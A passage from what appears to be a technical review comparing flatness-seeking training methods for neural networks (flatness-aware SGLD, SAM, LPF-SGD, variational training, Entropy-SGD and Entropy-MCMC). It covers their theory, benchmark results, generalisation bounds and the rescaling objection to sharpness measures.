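#### Tying the perturbation to the temperature

The two kinds of noise have separate strengths, σ and β, which Bruno and colleagues link by

σ = β^(−(1+η)/4).

Here η is a constant between 0 and 1, not a learning rate. Its limits come from the exponent of the Gibbs distribution, where β multiplies every term of the smoothed loss. The trace term in the exponent is proportional to βσ² = β^((1−η)/2), which grows with β if η < 1. The higher-order terms that the approximation omits are at most proportional to βσ⁴d² = β^(−η)d², which shrinks as β grows if η > 0. At large β, the trace term is therefore much larger than the error.

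The experiments used η = 0.1 and searched for the best β between 10⁷ and 10⁹. At β = 10⁸, σ is 0.0063, so a Hessian trace of 200 would give a penalty of about 0.004. Local entropy at the same temperature would give the digit classifier a penalty of only about 0.000014, assuming each of its roughly 2,900 curved directions contributed a logarithm of 1. Gaussian smoothing therefore still noticeably favors flat minima at temperatures where local entropy barely does.

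However, β = 10⁸ is too small for the theory. For the digit classifier, β^(−0.1)d² is about 360 million, and reducing it to 1 would require β to be about 10⁹⁴. This is a worst-case estimate, so the trace may still be a good approximation in practice, but the theorem does not establish that. Raising β also shrinks σ, which weakens the flatness penalty. Bruno and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and intend the method for finite β.

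Using one perturbation per step adds noise of about σλξ′ to the gradient in a direction with curvature λ. At h = 0.1 and β = 10⁸, this noise has about 200 times the variance of the Langevin noise when λ = 1, and it is the larger of the two whenever λ is above about 0.07. The effective temperature in high-curvature directions is therefore much higher than β indicates. The effect disappears as h goes to zero, but at practical step sizes it might help the weights leave sharp valleys.

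#### What the error bounds guarantee

The main theorem bounds the distance between the weights after k steps and the target distribution by

D₁ exp(−chk/2) + D₂√h + D₃,

leaving out the dependence on the starting point. The first term covers the time needed to forget the start, the second the finite step size, and D₃ the difference between Gaussian smoothing and the trace penalty. A similar theorem bounds how far the trace-penalised loss stays above its minimum. Both allow many valleys, unlike the theory of Entropy-MCMC, but they require a loss with four continuous derivatives, which rules out ReLU networks.

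The constants make the bounds uninformative for real networks. D₁ and D₂ can grow exponentially in

β + d + dβ^((1−η)/2) + d²β^(−η).

For the digit classifier at β = 10⁸, this sum is about 650 million, so if the unknown factor multiplying it is 1, the constants have about 280 million digits. D₃ does not grow exponentially, but its leading terms add up to about 110,000 if their constants are 1. For comparison, the digit classifier's weight vector has a length of about 11 if a typical weight is 0.05. Bruno and colleagues note that exponential constants are standard in this area and come from the proof technique. But some exponential dependence on β is unavoidable, as it is for ordinary SGLD.

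#### Does the coupling matter?

Bruno and colleagues tested the coupling by varying σ and β independently. They trained a ResNet-34 three times per setting on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with human labelling errors. They first varied σ with β fixed at 10⁸, then varied β with σ fixed at 0.001. In both cases, accuracy was highest where the implied η lay between 0 and 1.

This is a loose test, because at β = 10⁸ every σ from 0.0001 to 0.01 corresponds to an η between 0 and 1, and at σ = 0.001 so does every β from 10⁶ to 10¹². Bruno and colleagues report that accuracy was stable across much of the range, which shows that the method is easy to tune and that its performance hardly depends on the exact coupling. According to the formula, the best σ should shrink as β grows. Checking this would require finding the best σ at several values of β, but they varied σ at only one.

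They also did not use the coupling in all their experiments. For the comparison with Entropy-MCMC, they used that method's temperature settings and fixed σ at 0.001. Those results support training with perturbed gradients and noise, but not the formula that links the two.

Changing the inference objective can also make a sampler favour flat regions. Bruno and colleagues cite the example of *Flat Posterior Does Matter for Bayesian Model Averaging* (Lim et al., 2025), which averages the predictions of networks from wide minima.

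## How does sampling compare with minimising a smoothed loss directly?

In published tests, minimising a smoothed loss directly works about as well as sampling, and the simplest direct method needs no more gradients than SGD. The best samplers score slightly higher on some image benchmarks, but they average the predictions of 16 networks, while most of the methods they are compared with appear to use only one.

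### Random perturbation and low-pass filtering

Random weight perturbation is the simplest direct method. Each step computes a minibatch gradient at randomly shifted weights and applies it to the original ones:

w ← w − h g(w + σξ).

On average, this is gradient descent on the Gaussian-smoothed loss f_σ, which penalises the trace of the Hessian. Adding Langevin noise to the update would turn it into flatness-aware SGLD.

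Low-pass-filter SGD (LPF-SGD), the method of Bisla and colleagues, splits each minibatch into M parts, perturbs the weights differently for each part, and averages the M gradients. Each example still goes through the network once per step, so LPF-SGD needs about as much arithmetic as SGD. On a GTX 1080 graphics card, one step on a wide residual network took 0.100 seconds with SGD, 0.115 with LPF-SGD at M = 2, 0.196 with LPF-SGD at M = 8, and 0.202 with SAM.

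LPF-SGD also adds more noise to filters (groups of weights that compute one feature) with larger weights. In the paper's algorithm, the noise variance is proportional to the filter's norm. This partly corrects for the very different curvatures that equivalent networks can have. In the two-weight network with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², equal noise on both weights makes the penalty at (10, 0.1) 50 times the penalty at (1, 1). If each weight counts as a filter, LPF-SGD's scaling reduces the ratio to about 5. Making the standard deviation, rather than the variance, proportional to the norm would reduce it to 1.

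Bisla and colleagues can also widen the noise during training, because they think flatness matters most near the end. Scoping in Entropy-SGD instead shrinks the neighbourhood over time.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

SAM aims to minimise the highest loss within a distance r of the weights. Finding that point exactly would be too expensive, so SAM assumes that it lies straight uphill:

w ← w − h g(w + r g(w)/‖g(w)‖).

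The two gradients use the same minibatch, and the second cannot start until the first is finished.

If the loss is nearly linear over the distance r, its highest nearby value is f + r‖∇f‖. This doesn't explain a preference for flat minima, because ∇f is zero at every minimum. Monzio Compagnoni, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *An SDE for Modeling SAM*, show that minibatches change the picture. When r is of the order of √h, SAM behaves like SGD on the loss

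f(w) + r E‖g(w)‖,

with extra noise that grows with the curvature. The expected length of a minibatch gradient stays positive at a minimum because the examples pull in different directions. If the disputed approximation C ≈ H/b holds, the penalty is at most r√(tr H/b). For r = 0.05, a trace of 200 and minibatches of 128, that is about 0.06. With a much smaller r, of the order of h, SAM behaves like plain SGD.

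SAM also has trouble settling in sharp valleys. With exact gradients, it eventually jumps between two points on opposite sides of the bottom, each at a distance of hλr/(2 − hλ) from it. For h = 0.01 and r = 0.05, this distance is 0.05 in a valley of curvature 100 and 0.00025 in one of curvature 1. The jumps raise the loss by 0.125 in the sharp valley and by almost nothing in the wide one. Gradient descent with the same h would reach the bottom of both valleys.

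SAM's uphill step can keep the weights near a saddle point. Along a direction of negative curvature, the loss peaks at the saddle, so the uphill step moves towards it. If the weights are within r of the peak, the step overshoots, and the descent step, which uses the gradient from the far side, moves the weights back towards the saddle. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues find that SAM can stay near a saddle for a long time before noise moves it away.

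### Variational training

Variational training learns a whole distribution q over the weights, usually a Gaussian. With an inverse temperature β, it minimises

E_q[f(w)] − (1/β) × entropy of q.

Variational inference picks the member of the chosen family closest to the Gibbs distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the direct method most like sampling, but a single Gaussian can describe only one basin.

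If the variance of q is fixed, so is the entropy, and the objective reduces to the Gaussian-smoothed loss. If training also adjusts the variance, the best value in a direction with curvature λ is 1/(βλ), which is the spread of the Gibbs distribution in that direction. The objective at a quadratic minimum then equals

f_min + (1/2β) Σ log λᵢ + a constant,

which is the free energy that determines a basin's probability under Langevin sampling. Learning the variance therefore replaces the trace penalty with the sampler's own preference for width, including its weakness at low temperatures.

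| Method | Quantity minimised | Gradients per step |
|---|---|---|
| Random weight perturbation | Average loss under Gaussian noise | 1 |
| LPF-SGD | The same, with noise scaled to the filters | M, each on 1/M of a minibatch |
| SAM | Approximately the highest loss within r | 2, in sequence |
| Variational training | Average loss under q, minus its entropy divided by β | 1 or more, in parallel |

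The number of perturbations per step affects more than the cost. Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*, studied the version with fixed variance. Neural networks often train with their largest curvature close to 2/h, the stability limit of gradient descent with learning rate h. With S perturbations per step, the expected loss along a single direction falls only if

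λ < (2/h) · m²/(m² + σ²/S),

where m is the distance from the bottom of the valley. (Their formula looks more complicated because it uses the gradient in place of m.) At h = 0.1, the limit is 20 without perturbations. With σ = 0.01, S = 1 and m = 0.01, it drops to 10.

As S grows, the limit returns to 2/h. In a quadratic valley, the lower limit therefore comes entirely from the noise left by averaging few perturbations, not from the smoothing itself. Ghosh and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradients. The perturbed runs ended with lower curvature than gradient descent, roughly where the formula predicts. A direct method with one perturbation per step is also noisy, so direct minimisation is less distinct from sampling than the names suggest.

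### How many steps does it take to reach a flat minimum?

*How to Escape Sharp Minima with Random Perturbations* (Ahn, Jadbabaie and Sra, 2024) gives the clearest theoretical results for the direct methods. It measures flatness by the trace of the Hessian divided by the number of weights, tr H/d. Large networks often have connected sets of minima, like the floor of a curved valley. The paper calls a point on the floor flat if, to first order, a small move along the floor would not reduce the trace. Its algorithms look for a point within ε of a place on the floor where the slope of tr H/d along the floor is at most √ε.

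Both algorithms take ordinary gradient steps until the gradient is small. After that, each step works as follows:

1. Compute the full training gradient ∇f(w).
2. Shift the weights by a distance r and compute a gradient there.
3. Keep only the part v of this gradient that is perpendicular to ∇f(w).
4. Update w ← w − h(∇f(w) + v).

In the first algorithm the shift is in a random direction. The linear effect of the shift averages to zero. The quadratic effect leaves v with an average of ½r² times the gradient of tr H/d, apart from the projection in step 3, so subtracting v lowers the trace. The algorithm needs only first derivatives, although the gradient of the trace is a third derivative of the loss. It reaches the goal in a number of steps of order

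ε⁻³.

The other algorithm resembles SAM. It picks a single training example, shifts the weights along that example's gradient, either forwards or backwards, and computes the gradient of the same example there. The number of steps is of order

(1/(dε²)) · max(1, 1/(d³ε)).

The speed-up comes from using directions in which the loss is curved. A random direction lies mostly in the flat directions of a large network, so the curvature along it is only the average, tr H/d. The gradient of one example points along a direction in which that example's loss is curved. Averaging the curvature along these gradients over the examples gives the full trace, a signal d times stronger.

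For large d, this formula understates how hard the problem is. At ε = 0.01 and d = 47,658, the size of the digit classifier, it gives 0.2 steps, ignoring constant factors. The theorem also requires a final stretch of gradient descent, of order (1/ε) log(1/ε) steps, which does not shrink as d grows. Dividing the trace by d also loosens the target, since for the digit classifier a slope of 0.1 in tr H/d is a slope of about 4,800 in tr H. The result for the SAM-like algorithm assumes that the network can fit every training example exactly at finite weights, which excludes cross-entropy with fixed labels.

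Ahn and colleagues tested both algorithms on a ResNet-18 that started at a deliberately bad minimum, with 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and 48% on the test images. They set the learning rate to 0.001, which was low enough that plain SGD stayed at that minimum. Both kinds of perturbation raised the test accuracy while the training accuracy stayed at 100%. The SAM-like version raised it faster, even with a smaller r, and worked especially well with a batch size of 1.

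#### Why this looks so much faster than Langevin dynamics

These step counts are polynomial, while the guarantees for Langevin dynamics can be exponential in β and d. But the polynomial counts are for an easier problem, in which the algorithms start close to a set of minima and move along it. An isolated minimum counts as flat however sharp it is, because there are no neighbouring minima to move to. The theorems don't show that random perturbation or SAM can cross a barrier to a wider valley. The Langevin bounds are so large because they include the time needed to cross such barriers.

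Direct smoothing has an advantage on a connected floor, though. Suppose the two-weight network again starts at (5, 0.2), where the loss is zero and the curvature is about 50. Gaussian smoothing adds exactly σ²(w₁² + w₂²) plus a constant to this loss, so it acts like weight decay and pulls the weights towards (1, 1). With σ = 0.05 and h = 0.01, gradient descent on the smoothed loss reaches about (1.1, 0.9) in 42,000 steps. Langevin dynamics at β = 50,000 has no such pull. It would need roughly 40 million steps to diffuse that far along the floor, and it could just as well move in the opposite direction.

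### Random perturbation against Entropy-SGD

Bisla and colleagues ran the most direct comparison between smoothing and Entropy-SGD. They gave Entropy-SGD five inner steps and a fifth as many epochs, so it made the same number of passes over the data as SGD. The table shows the percentage of validation images misclassified by networks trained without data augmentation, averaged over five runs.

| Network and data | SGD | Entropy-SGD | SAM | LPF-SGD |
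|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 38.3 | 38.2 | 36.2 | 30.0 |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 32.7 | 33.5 | 30.7 | 29.9 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 64.1 | 64.7 | 63.1 | 59.1 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 36.5 | 40.9 | 35.9 | 35.4 |

LPF-SGD used M = 1 in all these runs, so it was random weight perturbation with scaled noise. It beat Entropy-SGD in every comparison and used about as much compute as SGD.

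The gains are smaller with data augmentation, which people normally use to train these networks. Bisla and colleagues tested five larger architectures on both CIFAR datasets with three levels of augmentation, for a total of 30 settings. LPF-SGD had a lower error than SGD in 29 settings and the same error in the other. Entropy-SGD had a higher error than SGD in 26. On CIFAR-100, LPF-SGD matched or beat SAM in every setting, but on CIFAR-10 SAM had the lower error in six settings and LPF-SGD in four. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet with basic augmentation, SAM and LPF-SGD had nearly the same error, 29.49% and 29.45%, compared with 30.24% for SGD.

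The tuning may have favoured LPF-SGD over SAM. In the runs without augmentation, LPF-SGD's noise level differed between datasets, while SAM's radius stayed at the 0.05 its designers recommend. Bisla and colleagues did search over Entropy-SGD's scope settings and inner step size, but its poor results still conflict with those of Pittorino and colleagues, who found that it usually beat SGD with the same number of passes. Bisla and colleagues used Pittorino's code, so the difference probably comes from the training recipes. Entropy-SGD's advantage clearly does not carry over reliably between recipes.

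### Samplers against direct methods

Li and Zhang compared Entropy-MCMC with both families on a ResNet-18. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, and the average negative log-probability of the correct class (NLL; lower is better). Entropy-SGLD is Entropy-SGD with Langevin noise in the outer loop as well as the inner one, and bSAM is a Bayesian variant of SAM. The last row comes from Bruno and colleagues, who followed the same protocol.

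| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.87 ± 0.04 | 0.205 | 76.49 ± 0.27 | 0.935 |
| Entropy-SGD | 95.11 ± 0.09 | 0.184 | 77.45 ± 0.03 | 0.895 |
| SAM | 95.25 ± 0.12 | 0.166 | 78.41 ± 0.22 | 0.876 |
| bSAM | 95.53 ± 0.09 | 0.165 | 78.92 ± 0.25 | 0.870 |
| SGLD | 95.47 ± 0.11 | 0.167 | 78.79 ± 0.35 | 0.854 |
| Entropy-SGLD | 94.46 ± 0.24 | 0.194 | 77.98 ± 0.39 | 0.897 |
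| Entropy-MCMC | 95.69 ± 0.06 | 0.162 | 79.16 ± 0.07 | 0.840 |
| Flatness-aware SGLD | 95.73 ± 0.07 | 0.144 | 78.53 ± 0.21 | 0.810 |

On ImageNet, Li and Zhang's ResNet-50 reached 76.05% accuracy with SGD, 76.68% with SGLD and 77.10% with Entropy-MCMC. They did not test SAM or Entropy-SGD in this experiment, so it doesn't show how sampling compares with minimising a smoothed loss directly.

The reported results put the two flatness-seeking samplers slightly ahead of SAM. But plain SGLD also beats SAM on both CIFAR datasets, although nothing in its design favours flat minima beyond the Gibbs distribution itself. Plain SGLD achieves most of Entropy-MCMC's improvement over SGD: 0.60 of 0.82 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 2.30 of 2.67 on CIFAR-100 and 0.63 of 1.05 on ImageNet. Entropy-SGLD, which adds local entropy to SGLD, does worse than plain SGLD.

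#### How much of the gain is averaging?

Averaging could also explain the samplers' results, because every sampler in Li and Zhang's table averages the predictions of 16 networks collected along its run. This usually improves predictions even if none of the networks is especially flat. The NLL of the averaged prediction is never higher than the networks' mean NLL. For example, if two networks give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their mean NLL is 0.65, but the NLL of the averaged probability, 0.6, is only 0.51.

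It is unclear how much of SGLD's lead over SAM comes from Langevin noise, because Li and Zhang did not average snapshots (copies of the weights saved during training) from SGD or SAM. Bruno and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They describe averaging 16 snapshots for optimisers as well as samplers, and they ran one optimiser themselves, an adaptive variant of SAM called ASAM. It had an NLL of 0.150 on CIFAR-10 and 0.814 on CIFAR-100, better than Entropy-MCMC and close to flatness-aware SGLD. They copied the other scores from Li and Zhang, so SAM and ASAM in their table probably differ in averaging as well as in the algorithm.

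Li and Zhang's appendix gives more reason to doubt that the noise matters much. SGLD and Entropy-MCMC both did best on CIFAR-10 at the lowest temperature tested, a millionth of the posterior's, with accuracies of 95.17% and 95.18%. The best noise schedule for Entropy-MCMC added no noise in the first 40 epochs of every 50. It reached 95.72%, against 95.61% with noise throughout, a difference about the size of the variation between runs. The best-scoring method is therefore mostly SGD with a guide variable, a cyclical step size and a little noise before each time it collects networks.

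Entropy-MCMC and SGLD both average 16 networks, so averaging alone can't explain the gap between them. The gap is 0.2 to 0.4 points on clean images and larger on heavily corrupted CIFAR images, where SGD scored 55.81%, SGLD 56.98% and Entropy-MCMC 58.17%. The guide may well help on corrupted images, but Entropy-MCMC also includes guide weights in its 16 networks, so greater variety among them could produce the same result.

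#### Baselines that move

The uncertainty in the baseline scores is about as large as the reported gains over them. Li and Zhang report accuracy on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation in both their main table and an appendix table. The appendix table gives 95.59% for SGD, 95.64% for SGLD and 95.79% for Entropy-MCMC. SGD's score is 0.72 points higher than in the main table, and higher than SAM's score in that table. Entropy-MCMC's lead over SGD is 0.20 points in the appendix, compared with 0.82 in the main table. Without augmentation, plain SGLD scores lower than SGD (89.24% against 89.60%), and Entropy-MCMC scores 89.87%.

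Another problem is that the two papers list different scores for the same baselines. Both tested whether networks trained on CIFAR-10 could recognise that pictures of house numbers were unlike their training images. They measured this by the area under the ROC curve, which is 100% for perfect separation. Li and Zhang report 98.01% for SAM and 98.65% for Entropy-MCMC. Bruno and colleagues attribute their baseline scores to Li and Zhang, but list 94.23% for SAM and 98.15% for Entropy-MCMC. Their own method scores 98.91%, the highest with either set of numbers, but SAM is a close competitor with Li and Zhang's scores and one of the worst methods in the table with theirs.

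### Flatness-aware SGLD on noisy labels

Bruno and colleagues' other tests avoid the averaging problem because they use flatness-aware SGLD as an ordinary optimiser. The tests used datasets with wrong labels, including CIFAR-100N, which has human labelling errors like CIFAR-10N, and WebVision, whose labels came automatically from web searches. The ResNet accuracies below are averages over five runs.

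| Network and data | SGD | SAM | ASAM | Flatness-aware SGLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10N | 89.31 | 91.53 | 91.73 | 91.37 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100N | 58.47 | 59.18 | 60.79 | 61.51 |
| ResNet-34, WebVision | 71.87 | 73.49 | 73.46 | 73.95 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10N | 89.41 | 90.88 | 91.25 | 90.86 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100N | 57.52 | 59.01 | 60.47 | 61.26 |
| ResNet-50, WebVision | 71.11 | 72.52 | 71.92 | 73.54 |
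| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10N | 94.64 | 96.75 | 96.25 | 96.45 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100N | 71.80 | 74.66 | 74.86 | 75.67 |

ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, was fine-tuned on the noisy labels. SAM or ASAM did best on CIFAR-10N with all three networks, and flatness-aware SGLD did best on the harder datasets. It beat ASAM by 0.7 to 0.8 points on CIFAR-100N, which is about as much as results varied between runs. On WebVision with ResNet-34, SAM had slightly higher top-5 accuracy than flatness-aware SGLD, at 90.32% against 90.03%.

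Flatness-aware SGLD is about as accurate as SAM but takes little more than half the time per epoch. With ResNet-34, an epoch took 22.0 seconds for SGD, 23.7 for flatness-aware SGLD and 41.3 for SAM. With the vision transformer, the times were 343, 346 and 657 seconds.

Bruno and colleagues tuned each optimiser with 20 trials. They point out that this favoured SAM, whose trials used about twice as much computing. But SAM had three settings to tune (learning rate, momentum and radius) and flatness-aware SGLD had only two, so 20 trials covered SAM's options less thoroughly.

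These results are good evidence for perturbing the weights but weak evidence for Langevin sampling, because the comparison doesn't include random perturbation without Langevin noise or SGLD without perturbation. At the temperatures Bruno and colleagues used, the perturbations add far more noise than the Langevin term wherever the curvature is substantial, so removing the Langevin term would probably leave the scores about the same.

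### How large are the networks?

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers of modest size. Li and Zhang's largest test of Entropy-MCMC used ResNet-50, which has about 26 million weights. Tests of flatness-aware SGLD and SAM both went up to ViT-B/16, which has about 86 million, but only for fine-tuning. Chaudhari and colleagues' largest test of Entropy-SGD used a language model with 66 million weights, trained on Penn Treebank. Researchers have run SGLD on language models with billions of weights, but to measure the width of a minimum, not to train the network.

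Bisla and colleagues tested the direct methods on German-to-English translation with a transformer. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Adam scored 20.97 on the test set, SAM 20.92 and LPF-SGD 21.14, and the differences between them are within the uncertainty of the runs. The Entropy-SGD version of Adam scored only 18.84.

The largest models trained variationally have been language models. Ghosh and colleagues cite Shen and colleagues (2024), who trained GPT-2 from scratch and got a lower validation perplexity than with AdamW, a standard variant of Adam. Ghosh and colleagues also cite experiments from 2024 and 2025 that fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, and improved its accuracy by 2.8% and its calibration (how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies) by 4.6%. The fine-tuning was low-rank, meaning it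 trained small added matrices and left the original weights unchanged, so the learned distribution covered far fewer than 7 billion weights.

Direct methods are easier to scale partly because they need less memory. At two bytes per weight, a 7-billion-weight network takes 14 gigabytes. Entropy-MCMC's guide would need another 14 gigabytes during training. Keeping 16 full networks for averaging would take 224 gigabytes, and each prediction would take 16 times the computation. Random perturbation needs no extra copy and produces a single network.

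## Do the flatter minima generalise better?

Flatter minima tend to generalise better among networks trained in nearly the same way. The relationship weakens or reverses when the networks differ in data augmentation, regularisation or the amount of training data. Theory does not settle the question either. Maximising local entropy minimises an expression that resembles a bound on the error, but the expression is not a valid bound for Entropy-SGD. A network's sharpness can also change greatly while its predictions stay the same.

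### Local entropy as a generalisation bound

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a randomised network, which draws its weights from a distribution Q each time it makes a prediction. One first chooses another distribution P, called the prior, without looking at the training data. If Q has a low training loss and stays close to P, its loss on new data must also be low. In the version that Dziugaite and Roy use, every Q satisfies the following with probability at least 1 − δ:

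loss on new data ≤ [E_Q[f(w′)] + (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))/β] / (1 − βB/(2N)).

KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q is from P. B is the largest possible loss, N is the number of training examples, and β can be any positive number below 2N/B. Flatness matters because at a sharp minimum, Q must be narrow to keep its training loss low, and a narrow Q is far from a wide P. Once Q is much narrower than P in some direction, halving its width in that direction adds about log 2, or 0.69, to the divergence.

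Dziugaite and Roy take P to be a Gaussian centred on the weights w, with variance 1/(βγ) in every direction. The Q that gives the lowest bound is then the local Gibbs distribution around w. For this Q, the training loss plus KL(Q‖P)/β equals the smoothed loss f_γ(w), so the bound becomes

[f_γ(w) + log(1/δ)/β] / (1 − βB/(2N)).

Maximising local entropy over w therefore means choosing the prior that minimises the bound. But the theorem requires a prior chosen without the training data, and Entropy-SGD uses that data to choose w, so the bound is invalid for the weights Entropy-SGD finds.

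Keeping the prior P centred on the initial weights w₀ would make the bound valid but usually useless. If Q is a Gaussian as wide as P but centred on w, the divergence adds (γ/2)‖w − w₀‖² to the numerator. With γ = 1 and a distance of 10, this term is 50, whereas Dziugaite and Roy cap the loss at 4. A smaller γ reduces the term but also widens both distributions, which raises the training loss.

The original Entropy-SGD experiments also used temperatures too low for the theorem to apply. With 60,000 training images and a maximum loss of 4, β must be below 30,000, so the thermal noise ε must be above 0.008, at least eight times the values that Chaudhari and colleagues used.

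### Random labels

The bound can fail badly when labels are random. Dziugaite and Roy trained a convolutional network with 126,711 weights on two-class MNIST, once with the true labels and once with random labels. With random labels, a training error well below 50% indicates overfitting.

Entropy-SGD overfitted the random labels at a thermal noise of 0.005 and below, a range that includes every setting in the original experiments. At 0.01, it did not fit the random labels and did well on the true ones, though not as well as SGD. Plain SGLD still overfitted at 0.01. At 0.05, its training and test errors were nearly equal on both sets of labels, but its error on the true labels was considerably higher than SGD's.

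The noise level largely determines whether Entropy-SGD can memorise its training data. However, memorising random labels does not imply poor performance on true ones. SGD overfitted the random labels most, but it also had the lowest test error when trained on the true labels.

### Entropy-SGLD

Dziugaite and Roy fix this by letting the prior depend on the data only weakly. They choose it with a differentially private algorithm, which limits how much any single example can affect the result. An algorithm is a-differentially private if replacing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of eᵃ. A PAC-Bayes bound still holds for a prior chosen this way, but it is slightly looser.

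The outer-loop noise in Entropy-SGLD provides this privacy by making w an approximate sample from exp(yF(w)) instead of a maximiser of F. Replacing one example changes the training loss by at most B/N and F by at most βB/N. The probability of any outcome therefore changes by at most a factor of exp(2yβB/N), where the 2 allows for the change in the normalising constant. With y = 1, B = 4 and β = √N ≈ 245, the privacy level a is about 0.033.

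On two-class MNIST, the randomised network had a test error of about 2%, and the bound on its error was roughly 3%. It did not overfit random labels even after thousands of epochs. Plain SGLD with the same privacy level had training and test errors about three percentage points higher, so local entropy seems to help when the noise is this strong.

Flatness enters these bounds through the divergence between Q and P, which adds almost nothing to them on MNIST or CIFAR-10. The bounds also include a privacy penalty of about 2a², which applies to the divergence between the training and true error rates. On MNIST the penalty is about 0.002, which is enough by itself to turn a training error of 2% into a bound of about 3%. The best result on CIFAR-10 had a training error of about 6%, a test error of 19% and a bound of 32%. There a = 0.32, and the privacy penalty alone raises 6% to 32%.

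The bounds also assume that SGLD has converged, because the privacy level applies to exact samples from exp(yF). Dziugaite and Roy ran the CIFAR-10 chains for 2,000 epochs and call the resulting bounds optimistic. Their test errors almost never exceeded the bounds, but a bound can hold in an experiment even if its assumptions fail. Obtaining the guarantee also raised the test error to 5 to 10 times that of SGD.

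### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that the sharpness of a ReLU network depends on which weights it uses to represent its function. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so multiplying all the first-layer weights of a two-layer network by α > 0 and dividing the second-layer weights by α leaves the outputs unchanged.

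The simplest example is a network with one hidden unit that computes w₂·max(0, w₁x). If it is trained only on x = 1 with target 1, its squared error for positive w₁ is (w₁w₂ − 1)², the two-weight loss from the earlier sections. Rescaling by α = 10 moves the weights from (1, 1) to the much sharper minimum at (10, 0.1).

In a larger network, rescaling divides the second derivatives within the first layer by α² and multiplies those in the second layer by α². If each layer contributes 100 to the trace of the Hessian, α = 10 changes the total from 200 to 10,001. Every minimum with a nonzero Hessian therefore has equivalent copies that are arbitrarily sharp. In networks with more layers, the Hessian can have many large eigenvalues at once, so a definition of flatness that allows a few sharp directions has the same problem.

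This proves that a sharp minimum can generalise as well as a flat one, but it does not show that training normally produces such unbalanced copies. Differences in scale still matter when comparing training methods. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026), a study of the optimiser Muon, notes that these differences are common between networks trained with different optimisers, and gives this as a reason for using scale-invariant measures.

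#### What rescaling does to a Langevin sampler

The effect of isotropic noise on a network depends on the scale of the layers. In the two-weight example, SGLD with a step size of 0.05 is stable near (1, 1), where the stability limit on the step size is 0.5, but unstable near (10, 0.1), where it is 0.01. Both points give the same predictions, but their local entropy differs. In the quadratic approximation with β = 1,000 and γ = 1, the smoothed loss is about 0.002 higher at (10, 0.1).

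Volume is even more sensitive to scale when the layers differ in size. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units, 10 outputs and no biases has 78,400 weights in the first layer and 1,000 in the second. Multiplying the first-layer weights by α and dividing the second-layer weights by α multiplies the volume of any region by α^(78,400 − 1,000). With α = 1.01, the volume grows by a factor of about 10³³⁴. Without a penalty on large weights, the sampler would drift towards ever larger first-layer weights, and no Gibbs distribution would exist.

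Adding a penalty (c/2)‖w‖² to the loss stops the drift. The most probable rescaling is then the one at which

‖W₁‖² − ‖W₂‖² = (n₁ − n₂)/(βc),

where W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two layers and n₁ and n₂ are their numbers. With β = 50,000 and c = 0.0005, the right-hand side is about 3,100, which requires a typical first-layer weight of at least 0.2. The temperature therefore helps to set the scale of the layers, whatever function the network has learned.

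In equilibrium, rescaling the weights does not make the odds between two functions ambiguous, because the probability of a function is the total over all its rescaled copies. That total depends on the weight penalty but is the same whichever copy one starts from. A short chain explores only the neighbourhood of one copy, so the rescaling objection applies fully to Entropy-SGD's estimate of local entropy.

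A method can also reduce sharpness without changing the network's predictions. Josz gives an example for networks that multiply two matrices and are trained to match a fixed matrix. All minima with zero loss compute the same product, so finding a flatter one cannot improve generalisation. A minimum is flat exactly when each of the two matrices has a spectral norm equal to the square root of the product's, where the spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.

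### Measures that ignore scale

One reply to the objection is to perturb each weight in proportion to its size. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) proves that the resulting measure, adaptive sharpness, does not change under rescaling. For small random perturbations, it is proportional to the sum of Hᵢᵢwᵢ² over all weights. In the two-weight example, this sum is 4 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The Fisher-based measure in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* serves the same purpose.

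Another reply is to normalise the weights. Weight normalisation writes each unit's weight vector as s·v/‖v‖, so the length of v doesn't affect the output. If that length is free to vary, the problem gets worse, because lengthening v makes the loss look flatter in v without changing the network. Dinh and colleagues conclude that every minimum then has both arbitrarily flat and arbitrarily sharp copies. Fixing the length of v prevents this rescaling.

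A sampler could also scale its noise to the size of each weight, but noise that depends on the current weights changes the long-run distribution unless the update includes a correction term.

Scale-invariant measures still have problems. One is that once a classifier labels every training example correctly, multiplying its last layer by a constant above 1 lowers both the loss and the adaptive sharpness without changing any predicted label. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also test a version of this measure that normalises the outputs.

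The other problem is that the right measure depends on the data. They show this with a linear model whose coefficients are products of two weights, cᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. With suitable scaling, average-case sharpness measures the sum of the |cᵢ| and worst-case sharpness measures the largest |cᵢ|. For the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), the sums are 1 and 1.6, while the maxima are 1 and 0.4, so the first solution is flatter by average-case sharpness and the second is flatter by worst-case sharpness. A small sum indicates good generalisation if only a few inputs matter, but a small maximum is the better indicator if they all matter.

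### Do flatter networks have lower test error?

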